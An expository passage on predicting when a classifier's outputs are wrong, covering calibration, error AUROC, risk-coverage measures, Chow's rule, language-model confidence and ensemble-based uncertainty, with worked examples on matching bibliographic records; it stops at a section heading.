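# Predicting when a classifier is wrong, and giving readable reasons for it

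## What it means to predict a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Every classifier in practical use is sometimes wrong. Misprediction detection is the attempt to identify which individual outputs are wrong before anyone has checked them against the truth. A detection method gives each output a risk score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Some methods also give a reason for the score that a person can read and check.

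Suppose two catalogues list scientific papers by title, authors and year, and a classifier takes one record from each and outputs "same paper" or "different papers". It outputs "same paper" for two records with nearly identical titles, one dated 1998 and the other 2001. That output is probably a misprediction, meaning that it differs from the true class, because records with different publication years are unlikely to describe the same paper. *Towards Interpretable and Learnable Risk Analysis for Entity Resolution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule to introduce its work on record matching. Equal years are only weak evidence of a match, since many papers come out every year. The rule can also fail because real catalogues contain many missing and mistyped values.

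Three questions about such a system are easy to confuse. The first is how often the classifier is wrong overall. The error rate answers this, but it is not much help to someone checking the outputs, because it doesn't show which ones are wrong. One of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used pairs records from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, with records from Google Scholar. Of its 41,416 candidate pairs, 5,073 are true matches. A program that always answered "different papers" would be right for 88% of the pairs. A far better classifier, with an error rate of 2%, would still be wrong about roughly 830 of them.

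A risk score estimates how likely a particular output is to be wrong. It should vary across input-output pairs, unlike the classifier's error rate, which is a single number for all of them.

An explanation of why an output is wrong can give a reason to doubt the output or describe what led the classifier to it. The differing years are a reason to doubt the output, but the classifier may have produced it because the titles were similar. A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output or the score. When a risk model computes its score from the year rule, the rule is a faithful reason for the score but does not explain the classifier's output. That may be enough for an auditor, since the rule still points to the mistake, but an engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know what led it to the output.

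*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines the task in a way that covers several research traditions. A scoring function assigns a number to a classifier's output, and a threshold on that number determines whether the system passes the output on or withholds it. The ability to withhold is called the reject option. Any scoring function qualifies as long as its purpose is to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The definition's target is the classifier's own errors, whereas a large body of work tests whether scores can identify unusual inputs. These targets can differ. For example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears may correctly label a breed of ape that was not in its training data and mislabel an ordinary bear.

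### Confidence and calibration

The risk score that takes the least computation comes from the classifier itself. A neural network classifier ends by computing one number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the number is 2 for "same paper" and 0 for "different papers", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. That probability is called its confidence, or the maximum softmax probability, and low confidence is treated as high risk.

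Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat. They also warned against taking it at face value. Because softmax uses an exponential, small changes in its inputs can produce large changes in the probabilities. Changing the 2 in the example to 4 raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

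Calibration is the property that would make the number safe to read. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the outputs with confidence *p* are right. Out of 100 outputs with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 correct ones. Hardly any two outputs have exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort outputs into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

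ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

An invented example illustrates this and every other measure. A classifier labels ten pairs of records with these confidences: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 (wrong), 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62 (wrong), 0.55. The mean confidence is 0.825 and the accuracy is 0.80, so on average the classifier looks well calibrated. Expected calibration error, however, depends on the number of bins. With two equal-width bins, all ten outputs fall into the upper one and the error is 0.025. With ten bins it is 0.205, because overconfidence in one bin no longer cancels underconfidence in another, and because some bins hold a single case, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1.

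### Ranking the errors

Someone with time to check only part of the list would start with the least confident output and work upwards. In the example, they would find the error at 0.62 on the second check, but the error at 0.95 only on the eighth of ten. The confidence order is close to useless here, even though the average calibration was fine.

Error AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means every wrong output ranks above every right one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs flagged as the threshold moves. The example has two wrong outputs and eight right ones, which makes sixteen pairs. The error at 0.62 has lower confidence than seven of the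 right outputs, and the error at 0.95 has lower confidence than two, so the error AUROC is 9/16, or 0.56.

When errors are rare, a score can have a high error AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. For a classifier with an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, confidence had an error AUROC of 93% but a precision–recall area for errors of only 43% (random scores would get 5%).

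Jaeger and colleagues raise a different objection, that error AUROC ignores how good the classifier is. Some scoring methods change how the classifier trains, and a method that makes the classifier worse may get a higher error AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. They wanted one number that counts both the errors a classifier makes and the errors a score fails to catch.

### Coverage, risk and the areas under their curves

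That number is based on two quantities. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. In the example, accepting the two most confident outputs gives a coverage of 0.2 and a selective risk of zero. Accepting a third raises the risk to 1/3. At half coverage the risk is 1/5, the same as with no rejection, so withholding five outputs for review has not reduced the error rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the ideal case, in which a perfect order would let a classifier with accuracy 0.80 accept up to 80% of its outputs without an error.

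The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For the ten outputs it is the mean of ten selective risks, 0.164. The error at 0.95 contributes 0.143 of this, and the error at 0.62 contributes 0.021. If the error at 0.95 had ranked first instead of third, its contribution would have roughly doubled, to 0.293. Selective risk is divided by the number of accepted outputs, so an error raises it more near the top of the list, where few outputs have been accepted.

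Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the general form of AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. It is an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs whose confidence is no higher than that error's. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the confidence ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit towards the top.

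For this reason, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a revised measure. Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert co-wrote both papers, and the later one withdraws the earlier one's recommendation of AURC as the main measure. The revised measure replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the share of *all* outputs that are both accepted and wrong, so the denominator no longer shrinks as fewer outputs are accepted. Averaging generalized risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), in which an error's weight is G and can never exceed one. If the error at 0.95 moved to the top of the list, its contribution would rise from 0.075 to 0.095.

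For right-or-wrong outcomes the measure has a closed form, with acc for accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

For the ten outputs, AUGRC is 0.4375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2² / 2 = 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. The 0.02 comes from the classifier being wrong two times in ten, and no score can remove it. The 0.07 comes from the bad ordering of the outputs. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, the more confident one is wrong. When the area is computed directly from a small sample, the result depends on how the ends of the coverage range are handled. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) interpolates between neighbouring levels of coverage, which gives 0.09 here. A plain average over the ten levels gives 0.10, and such a difference can change which of two methods scores better.

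The choice between AURC and AUGRC can matter in practice. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, and one had the worse AURC even though its classifier was more accurate and it ranked errors better. The cause was a few very confident errors out of 446. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found ambiguous images and wrong labels, so AURC in effect penalized a classifier for faults in the dataset. In their wider comparison of 13 scoring methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

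In other work, the choice between the two measures has mattered less. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared a method for image classification with its predecessor under both measures and reached the same conclusions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, by the formula, AUGRC and error AUROC must put two scores for the same classifier in the same order, because accuracy is fixed. AUGRC therefore adds information only when the classifiers differ as well as the scores. In the common case of a finished classifier and several candidate scores, error AUROC is enough to compare the scores' rankings.

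These measures are computed only from whether each output is right or wrong, so they don't reflect that some errors do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC by constructing pairs of systems with the same selective risk at every level of coverage but different total harm. In a library catalogue, merging two distinct papers might lose a record for good, while failing to merge two copies leaves a harmless duplicate. The ten-output example counts each as one error. Generalized risk allows a graded loss instead of a simple count, but someone has to decide how large a loss to assign to each kind of error.

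### Why calibration and ranking are different properties

The ten outputs had a mean confidence close to their accuracy, but ranking them by confidence did not separate the correct outputs from the wrong ones well. We can construct the other combinations of mean confidence and ranking just as easily by keeping the same outputs and changing only their confidence scores.

| Scores for the same ten outputs (accuracy 0.80) | Mean confidence | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
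|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed above | 0.825 | 0.56 | 0.164 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 for every output | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 for each right output, 0.98 for each wrong one | 0.988 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.02 |

Giving every output the score 0.80 is perfectly calibrated on this sample but doesn't help in choosing which outputs to check. The scores in the last row are badly overconfident, but they can be used to find every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ordering are independent requirements and that most uses need only one of them. Ordering is enough for withholding the riskiest 20% of outputs, or for keeping errors among accepted outputs below 5%, because the threshold can be set on a sample with known answers. Calibration matters when a person reads the number itself or when a rule refers to it, as in "send anything with a risk above 0.8 to a specialist".

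A real classifier's confidence can also rank errors well without being a reliable probability of being right. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 results, confidence ranked errors very well, but the wrong outputs had an average confidence of 80%. A person who read confidence as a probability would have trusted most of those wrong outputs, even though the right outputs generally scored higher.

More recently, in *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on the same photographs to an accuracy of 92.9% and got an error AUROC of 0.923 from confidence alone. By the formula, those figures give an AUGRC of about 0.0076, compared with 0.035 for random scores and 0.0025 for a perfect ranking. Confidence therefore came much closer to a perfect ranking than to a random one. The result comes from one training run of one classifier, tested on clean images much like the training data.

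Correcting a classifier's calibration doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to find. Many corrections stretch or compress the confidence scale without changing the order of the outputs, so error AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot argue that better selection needs scores that reorder the outputs.

### Five views and where they part

Researchers disagree about how to get a better order and a reason for it. Some hold that the classifier's own confidence is enough once it has been corrected to match observed frequencies. Others reply that one model's probability is a poor measure of uncertainty, which should be estimated separately, often from the disagreement among several models. Chen and colleagues train a separate risk model, LearnRisk, whose inputs are the classifier's output and readable rules such as the one about publication years. Related work uses logical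 rules to mark an output as an error outright. Other researchers explain errors through concepts that people recognise, or through error slices, which are groups of cases that can be described and on which the classifier is wrong unusually often.

These views differ on three points: which scores rank errors best, whether the stated reasons accurately describe the classifier or only correlate with its errors, and whether seeing the scores and reasons helps people catch more mistakes.

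## The view that calibrated confidence is enough

Suppose the classifier's probability of "same paper" were, for every pair of records, the true probability given everything in the two records. The chance that the output is wrong would then be one minus the top probability, and a separate risk score would add nothing. People who hold this view admit that real classifiers are often overconfident, but they would correct the confidence and then rely on it rather than build a second model.

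### When to withhold an output

Even with true probabilities, someone has to decide which outputs to check, and the answer depends on costs. Suppose that checking a pair of catalogue records takes 2 minutes and always reveals an error, while an error that slips through takes 20 minutes to repair later. Let *p* be the confidence. Accepting the output has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − *p*) minutes, and checking it costs 2 minutes, so checking is cheaper when 1 − *p* exceeds 2/20, or 0.1. In general:

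withhold the output when 1 − *p* > (cost of a review) / (cost of an error)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that it is the optimal rule for rejecting a classifier's errors, but that nobody can apply it directly because the true probabilities are unknown.

The ten outputs from the earlier example had confidences from 0.99 down to 0.55. If those confidences were true, accepting everything would require an expected 35 minutes of repairs, and checking everything would take 20 minutes. Chow's rule accepts the five outputs with a confidence of at least 0.90 and sends the others to review, for an expected total of 15.4 minutes. The output at 0.95 is wrong, so the actual total is 30 minutes. That doesn't refute the confidences, because even if all of them were true, those five outputs would contain at least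 one error about a quarter of the time.

True probabilities of being correct would also give the best ranking. At any level of coverage, accepting the outputs with the highest true probabilities would give the lowest expected error rate that any score computed from the same inputs could achieve.

The way most classifiers are trained gives some reason to expect their confidence to come near this ideal. They learn by minimizing log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they assign to the right class. Zhu and colleagues explain that log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. This is a theoretical argument for the confidence baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

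Confidence has also outperformed some newer scores. Zhu and colleagues took one network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared its confidence with four scores designed by other researchers to spot unusual inputs. Confidence had an error AUROC of 0.90, and the other four had between 0.79 and 0.85. Chow's rule suggests that this is because errors tend to occur where two classes are about equally probable, which is where confidence is low. An unusual input may lie far from all the training data, but a score that measures this distance can miss an ordinary input that falls between two classes.

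The argument is weakest where it treats calibrated probabilities as true ones. Calibration only requires each confidence level to be right on average. Suppose a classifier gives many outputs a confidence of 0.80, but half of them have a 99% chance of being right and the other half a 61% chance. The average is 80%, so these confidences are perfectly calibrated. With the times given above, Chow's rule sends all of these outputs to review, at 2 minutes each. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would accept the safer half and check the rest, which would take an average of 1.1 minutes per output, including time lost to errors. Zhu and colleagues use the term grouping loss for what a classifier loses by giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. Calibrated confidence gives the best decisions possible from confidence alone, but a score that uses other information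 may improve on it.

### How to rescale confidence

Platt scaling is a correction for classifiers with two classes. It starts from the classifier's raw score *s*, which is positive for "same paper" and negative for "different papers". Someone sets aside labelled pairs that the classifier did not train on, computes *s* for each, and finds the two numbers *a* and *b* for which this formula fits the true labels best:

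probability of "same paper" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The same *a* and *b* then apply to every new pair.

Temperature scaling, the method of Guo and colleagues, works for any number of classes and fits only one parameter, a positive number *T* called the temperature. It divides all the logits, the numbers that go into softmax, by *T* before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change. To find *T*, one tries different values on held-out labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. For example, if the logits are 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98. If only 88% of such predictions are right, the best temperature is about 2, because logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88.

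With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which outputs look riskiest. If *d* is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)). A larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of the outputs and the error AUROC stay the same. The same is true of any increasing rescaling of the confidence, as long as it is applied to every output.

Platt scaling is a partial exception, because *b* shifts the boundary between the classes. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, a "same paper" output with a score of 2 drops from a confidence of 0.88 to 0.73, while a "different papers" output with a score of −1.5 rises from 0.82 to 0.92. Their order reverses because the correction affects the two classes differently.

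With three or more classes, even a single temperature can change the order of outputs by confidence. Suppose one output has logits (3, 2.5, −10) and another has logits (3, 2, 2). At temperature 1 their confidences are 0.62 and 0.58. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second output now has the higher confidence. This happens because lowering the temperature takes more probability away from rivals that are further behind, and the second output's two rivals are further behind than the first output's one close rival.

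In practice, such reordering has not helped much. Zhu and colleagues fitted temperatures for three networks on each of two image datasets. When they fitted them on held-out data, error AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. When they chose the temperature on the test data itself, the most favourable choice possible, error AUROC rose by less than 0.25 points.

### Better calibration, worse error detection

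Other calibration methods change how the network trains, and these conflict more sharply with error detection. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, compared standard training with several such methods. Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with labels blended in the same proportion. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the right class from 1 to a value such as 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies with confidence. CS-KD penalizes the network when its probabilities differ between pictures of the same class, and the L1 penalty discourages large logits.

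The researchers trained four network designs three times each on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in a hundred classes. They also trained one network on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million images in a thousand classes. The methods did improve calibration. For ResNet110, one of the four designs, mixup reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%. Error AUROC went the other way:

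| Training method | ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.845 | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.914 | 0.827 |

The damage varies widely between methods. The CIFAR-10 networks lost eight or nine points with label smoothing, whereas the drop for ResNet110 with focal loss is much smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the drops for ResNet110 are only one to two points.

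These methods also change the classifier's accuracy, which error AUROC does not measure. Mixup made the CIFAR-100 networks more accurate, and it gave better AURC than standard training for three of the four designs. Someone training a classifier might therefore still prefer mixup, even though its remaining errors are harder to find.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to lower confidence in correct outputs. These methods reduce confidence on easy and hard examples alike, which can improve an overconfident network's calibration but leaves many correct outputs with the same middling confidence as wrong ones. In the researchers' plots, mixup and label smoothing improved calibration overall but worsened it among the correct outputs, which had become underconfident. A network can still be well calibrated when correct and wrong outputs share a confidence level, as long as the proportion that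 are correct matches that level, but the overlap makes errors harder to detect.

They don't conclude that a classifier has to give up calibration to get better error detection, or the reverse. Their method looks for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect its performance. It averages the weights over the course of training and trains against small disturbances to them. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, error AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and calibration error fell from 4.1% to 0.5%. This supports a modified form of the view, in which confidence is a good risk score if training makes it separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibrating it afterwards makes the numbers readable.

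### Cases where calibration helped

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied that suitable calibration can improve error detection in certain tasks. They object that most methods assume overconfidence, because they found many recent image classifiers to be underconfident. The Swin Transformer was underconfident on 86% of the ImageNet classes, and on 64% even after ordinary temperature scaling. Underconfidence sends correct outputs to human reviewers unnecessarily.

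Their method gives each class its own temperature. It first measures the average signed difference between confidence and accuracy in each class, which is positive for overconfident classes and negative for underconfident ones. It then adjusts the common temperature for each class in proportion to that difference. For the EfficientNet network on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the calibration error only from 14.5% to 14.4%, while the class-specific version reduced it to 1.4%. Because the correction differs between classes, it can also reorder the outputs.

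To test error detection, Ao and colleagues withheld a growing share of a network's riskiest outputs and measured the accuracy of the rest. Only ordinary temperature scaling and their own method did better than the uncalibrated network. Label smoothing gave the highest accuracy before any outputs were withheld, but fell behind once 5% were withheld. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm, because Ao and colleagues plot curves but report no error AUROC values, and they rank outputs by entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, rather than by confidence.

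Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) report a more recent result in favour of calibration in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, but their task was to find wrong labels in training data. In that task, the classifier's probability for a recorded label serves as evidence for or against the label, whereas misprediction detection assesses whether the classifier's own output is correct.

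Researchers tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets. Each detector ranked the training examples by how reliable their labels appeared. The researchers removed the lowest-ranked examples, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured success by its loss on test data. Calibrating the model inside each detector produced a statistically significant improvement for all four. Calibration helped with only a few dozen labelled examples, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred.

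The improvement seems to come from treating rare and common classes more evenly. A classifier tends to be underconfident about a rare class, so an uncalibrated detector gives low scores to that class's labels in general. In a set of text messages that was about 10% spam, the five labels that one uncalibrated detector scored lowest were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the lowest five included two spam messages that were labeled as legitimate in the data. Calibration could help detect mispredictions in the same way when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different classes. The experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure how well the calibrated scores rank a classifier's own errors.

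### Confidence when the classifier is a language model

A language model can classify text without any training for the task. The user puts the text and a list of labels in the prompt, and the model writes one of the labels. Two methods of getting a confidence from the model are common. The first is to combine the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a score for each label. The second is to ask in the prompt for a stated confidence, such as a percentage.

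When labels span several tokens, the probability of the first token may not distinguish between them. In a sentiment task, for example, "very positive" and "very negative" may share their first token. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, therefore score every permitted label token by token. In the simplest version, they multiply each label's token probabilities and rescale the results so that the labels' probabilities sum to one. They tested eleven models with freely available weights on five datasets, with between 3 and 151 labels.

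Averaged over nine of the models, scores from token probabilities had an error AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for stated confidence. Asking for the label ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave 0.57. All of these methods were about 72% accurate when the model used the full labels.

Ranking the methods by calibration again gave a different winner than ranking them by error AUROC. Asking for confidence in words, on a five-step scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the lowest average calibration error, 0.15. Its error AUROC was only 0.64, probably because a five-step scale leaves so many outputs tied. Individual models can still do well on both measures, as Qwen 3.5 9B did with one version of the token score, with a calibration error of 0.05 and an error AUROC of 0.79.

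Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the opposite order for Qwen3-32B. Averaged over four datasets, its stated confidence had an error AUROC of 0.66 and its token probabilities had 0.62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which they could not get token probabilities, reached 0.69 with stated confidence.

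They also show that stated confidence is coarse. On a set of 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. This limits the choice of thresholds. Withholding 24% of the outputs gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% meant moving to the next available threshold, which withheld 40%. Their solution combines the two sources. When the model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it could have written, and averaging over those digits gives a much finer score. This score reached 98% accuracy by withholding 28% of the outputs. Its average error AUROC was 0.67, slightly better than either source alone.

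The results may conflict partly because a token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed this for question answering with five models and four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they computed the answer's token probability. Token probabilities had an average error AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had 0.70, so whether it beat token probability depended on the choice of prompt, which many researchers don't report. The two classification studies also computed their token scores differently. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probability of the written label, while Cook and Song compared all the permitted labels. Either difference could have contributed to the disagreement,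 but no experiment has yet isolated the cause.

Reasoning before answering may also make token probabilities worse at predicting errors. When Merdjanovska and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason first, the error AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, while the AUROC of its stated confidence hardly changed. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the label, so the label's tokens get a high probability whether the label is right or wrong.

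Most of the other recent comparisons favour token probabilities, although they use exam-style questions and mostly small models. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), token probability was the best of the scores that need no training for three models, with an error AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on multiple-choice questions. A trained method did about as well on those questions, but on trivia questions it dropped to 0.55 while token probability rose to 0.78. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and African languages. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models' mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

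Users of the strongest models often have to rely on stated confidence because they can't get usable token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models on 18 classification tasks in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, and none of the services they used returned usable token probabilities. Some frontier models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the results for small models would suggest. The best model had a median calibration error of 0.066, but that figure doesn't measure how well its confidence separates wrong answers from correct ones.

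The study also included Jev, a commercial model that only chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence of 16 of the 19 language models, with a median calibration error of 0.157. Ibrahim and Zaki used it with a reject option, keeping its confident answers and passing the others to a language model. The combination matched the language model alone at a quarter to a half of the cost. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which human annotators receive any case where the model's highest label probability is below a threshold.

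Such a threshold is only as reliable as the confidence scores on the task at hand. One of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks was to judge the level of empathy in conversations between people giving and seeking support. Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right 38% of the time, against a base rate of 37%. With the repair and checking times from the catalogue example, Chow's rule would have accepted all these answers. Repairing the wrong ones would have taken an average of more than 12 minutes per accepted answer, compared with 2 minutes to check each one.

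## The view that uncertainty must be estimated separately

A classifier might give "same paper" a probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. Suppose two catalogue records have the same title and authors but no years, and half of the many similar pairs in the training data were matches. Then 0.5 is the best possible answer, and more training data of the same kind would not change it. Now suppose two records describe medieval manuscripts, while the training data covered only computer science papers. The classifier may again give 0.5, but a few hundred labelled manuscripts might make its answer confident and correct.

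Researchers call the doubt about the undated records aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The doubt about the manuscripts is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) notes that statisticians long treated uncertainty as almost the same thing as probability. The distinction between the two kinds became more important as machine learning moved into practical and safety-critical uses. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what one counts as knowledge, so the boundary between the two kinds depends on the situation. A librarian can settle the undated pair by looking up the missing years, so its uncertainty is irreducible only for someone limited to the two records.

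People who hold this view object that a single probability, even a perfectly calibrated one, does not show this difference. The difference matters because labelling more manuscripts would help with the manuscripts, while the undated records need more information about that pair.

### Splitting the entropy

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes several predictions for the same input, usually from several models. The standard method measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two classes is

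H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0 bits when *p* is 0 or 1. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the total like this:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures how unsure the models are individually. The mutual information stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is the average number of bits one would learn about the predicted class by finding out which model made the prediction, so it is zero if all the models give the same probabilities.

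Here are three invented ensembles of ten models, all with the same average:

| Probabilities of "same paper" | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five at 0.7, five at 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average confidence is 0.5 in every row, so Chow's rule would treat the three outputs the same way. Only the split shows that the models in the last row are each almost certain but give conflicting predictions.

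Variance can be split in a similar way. In the last row, the variance of the class is 0.25, of which 0.01 is the average variance within the models and 0.24 is the variance between them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favors the variance split, partly because it gives a separate result for each class.

Mutual information is a poor risk score by itself. The ensemble in the first row has zero mutual information, yet its output is wrong half the time if its probabilities are accurate. Total entropy is a more natural risk score, but with two classes it ranks outputs in the same order as the confidence of the averaged prediction. The split is mainly useful for choosing what to do about a doubtful output.

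Depeweg and colleagues show that mutual information is useful for choosing which cases to label next because it equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about a model's weights from learning an input's true answer. In one test, they drew 750 points mostly from three regions, with noise that varied by location, and trained a model to predict a number from each point's position. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the regions, where data was scarce, but total entropy did not identify those gaps. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists choosing cases to label, withholding doubtful outputs and detecting unusual inputs as standard uses of the decomposition.

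### Where the several predictions come from

The most direct method is to train several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five by default. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the whole training set in a different random order. The ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. The networks can be trained in parallel, but training and running all five takes about five times as much computation as a single classifier.

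An older method, bootstrapping, gives each model a different sample of the training data. Each sample consists of *n* random draws from the *n* training examples, with each example put back after it is drawn. Some examples come up repeatedly and others never, so when *n* is large, a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping suits models that would otherwise come out identical, such as logistic regression. Neural networks already differ because of their random starting weights, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. They suggest that the loss of training data outweighs the gain in variety.

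Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and normally the whole network is active once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training and running each input through the network repeatedly. Each run uses a different random part of the network and gives slightly different probabilities, which go into the same formulas as the probabilities from an ensemble.

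Gal and Ghahramani interpret these runs as approximate samples from the range of networks plausible given the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this when the share of the network to switch off is fixed without reference to the data, because the range of plausible networks must depend on the data. They find it more natural to think of dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

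Dropout requires less training than an ensemble but more computation for each prediction. Jaeger and colleagues ran each input through the network 50 times. At that rate, the 41,416 pairs of DBLP and Google Scholar records would require about two million runs, compared with about 207,000 for an ensemble of five.

All three methods measure disagreement, so they miss errors that the models share. If none of the training data included years, ten networks could all give "same paper" a probability of 0.99 for the records dated 1998 and 2001. The total entropy would be 0.08 bits and the mutual information zero, although the output is probably wrong. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Models that are too simple for their task can agree closely on an inaccurate prediction, because the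 spread among them does not include the error they share.

### Distance to the training data

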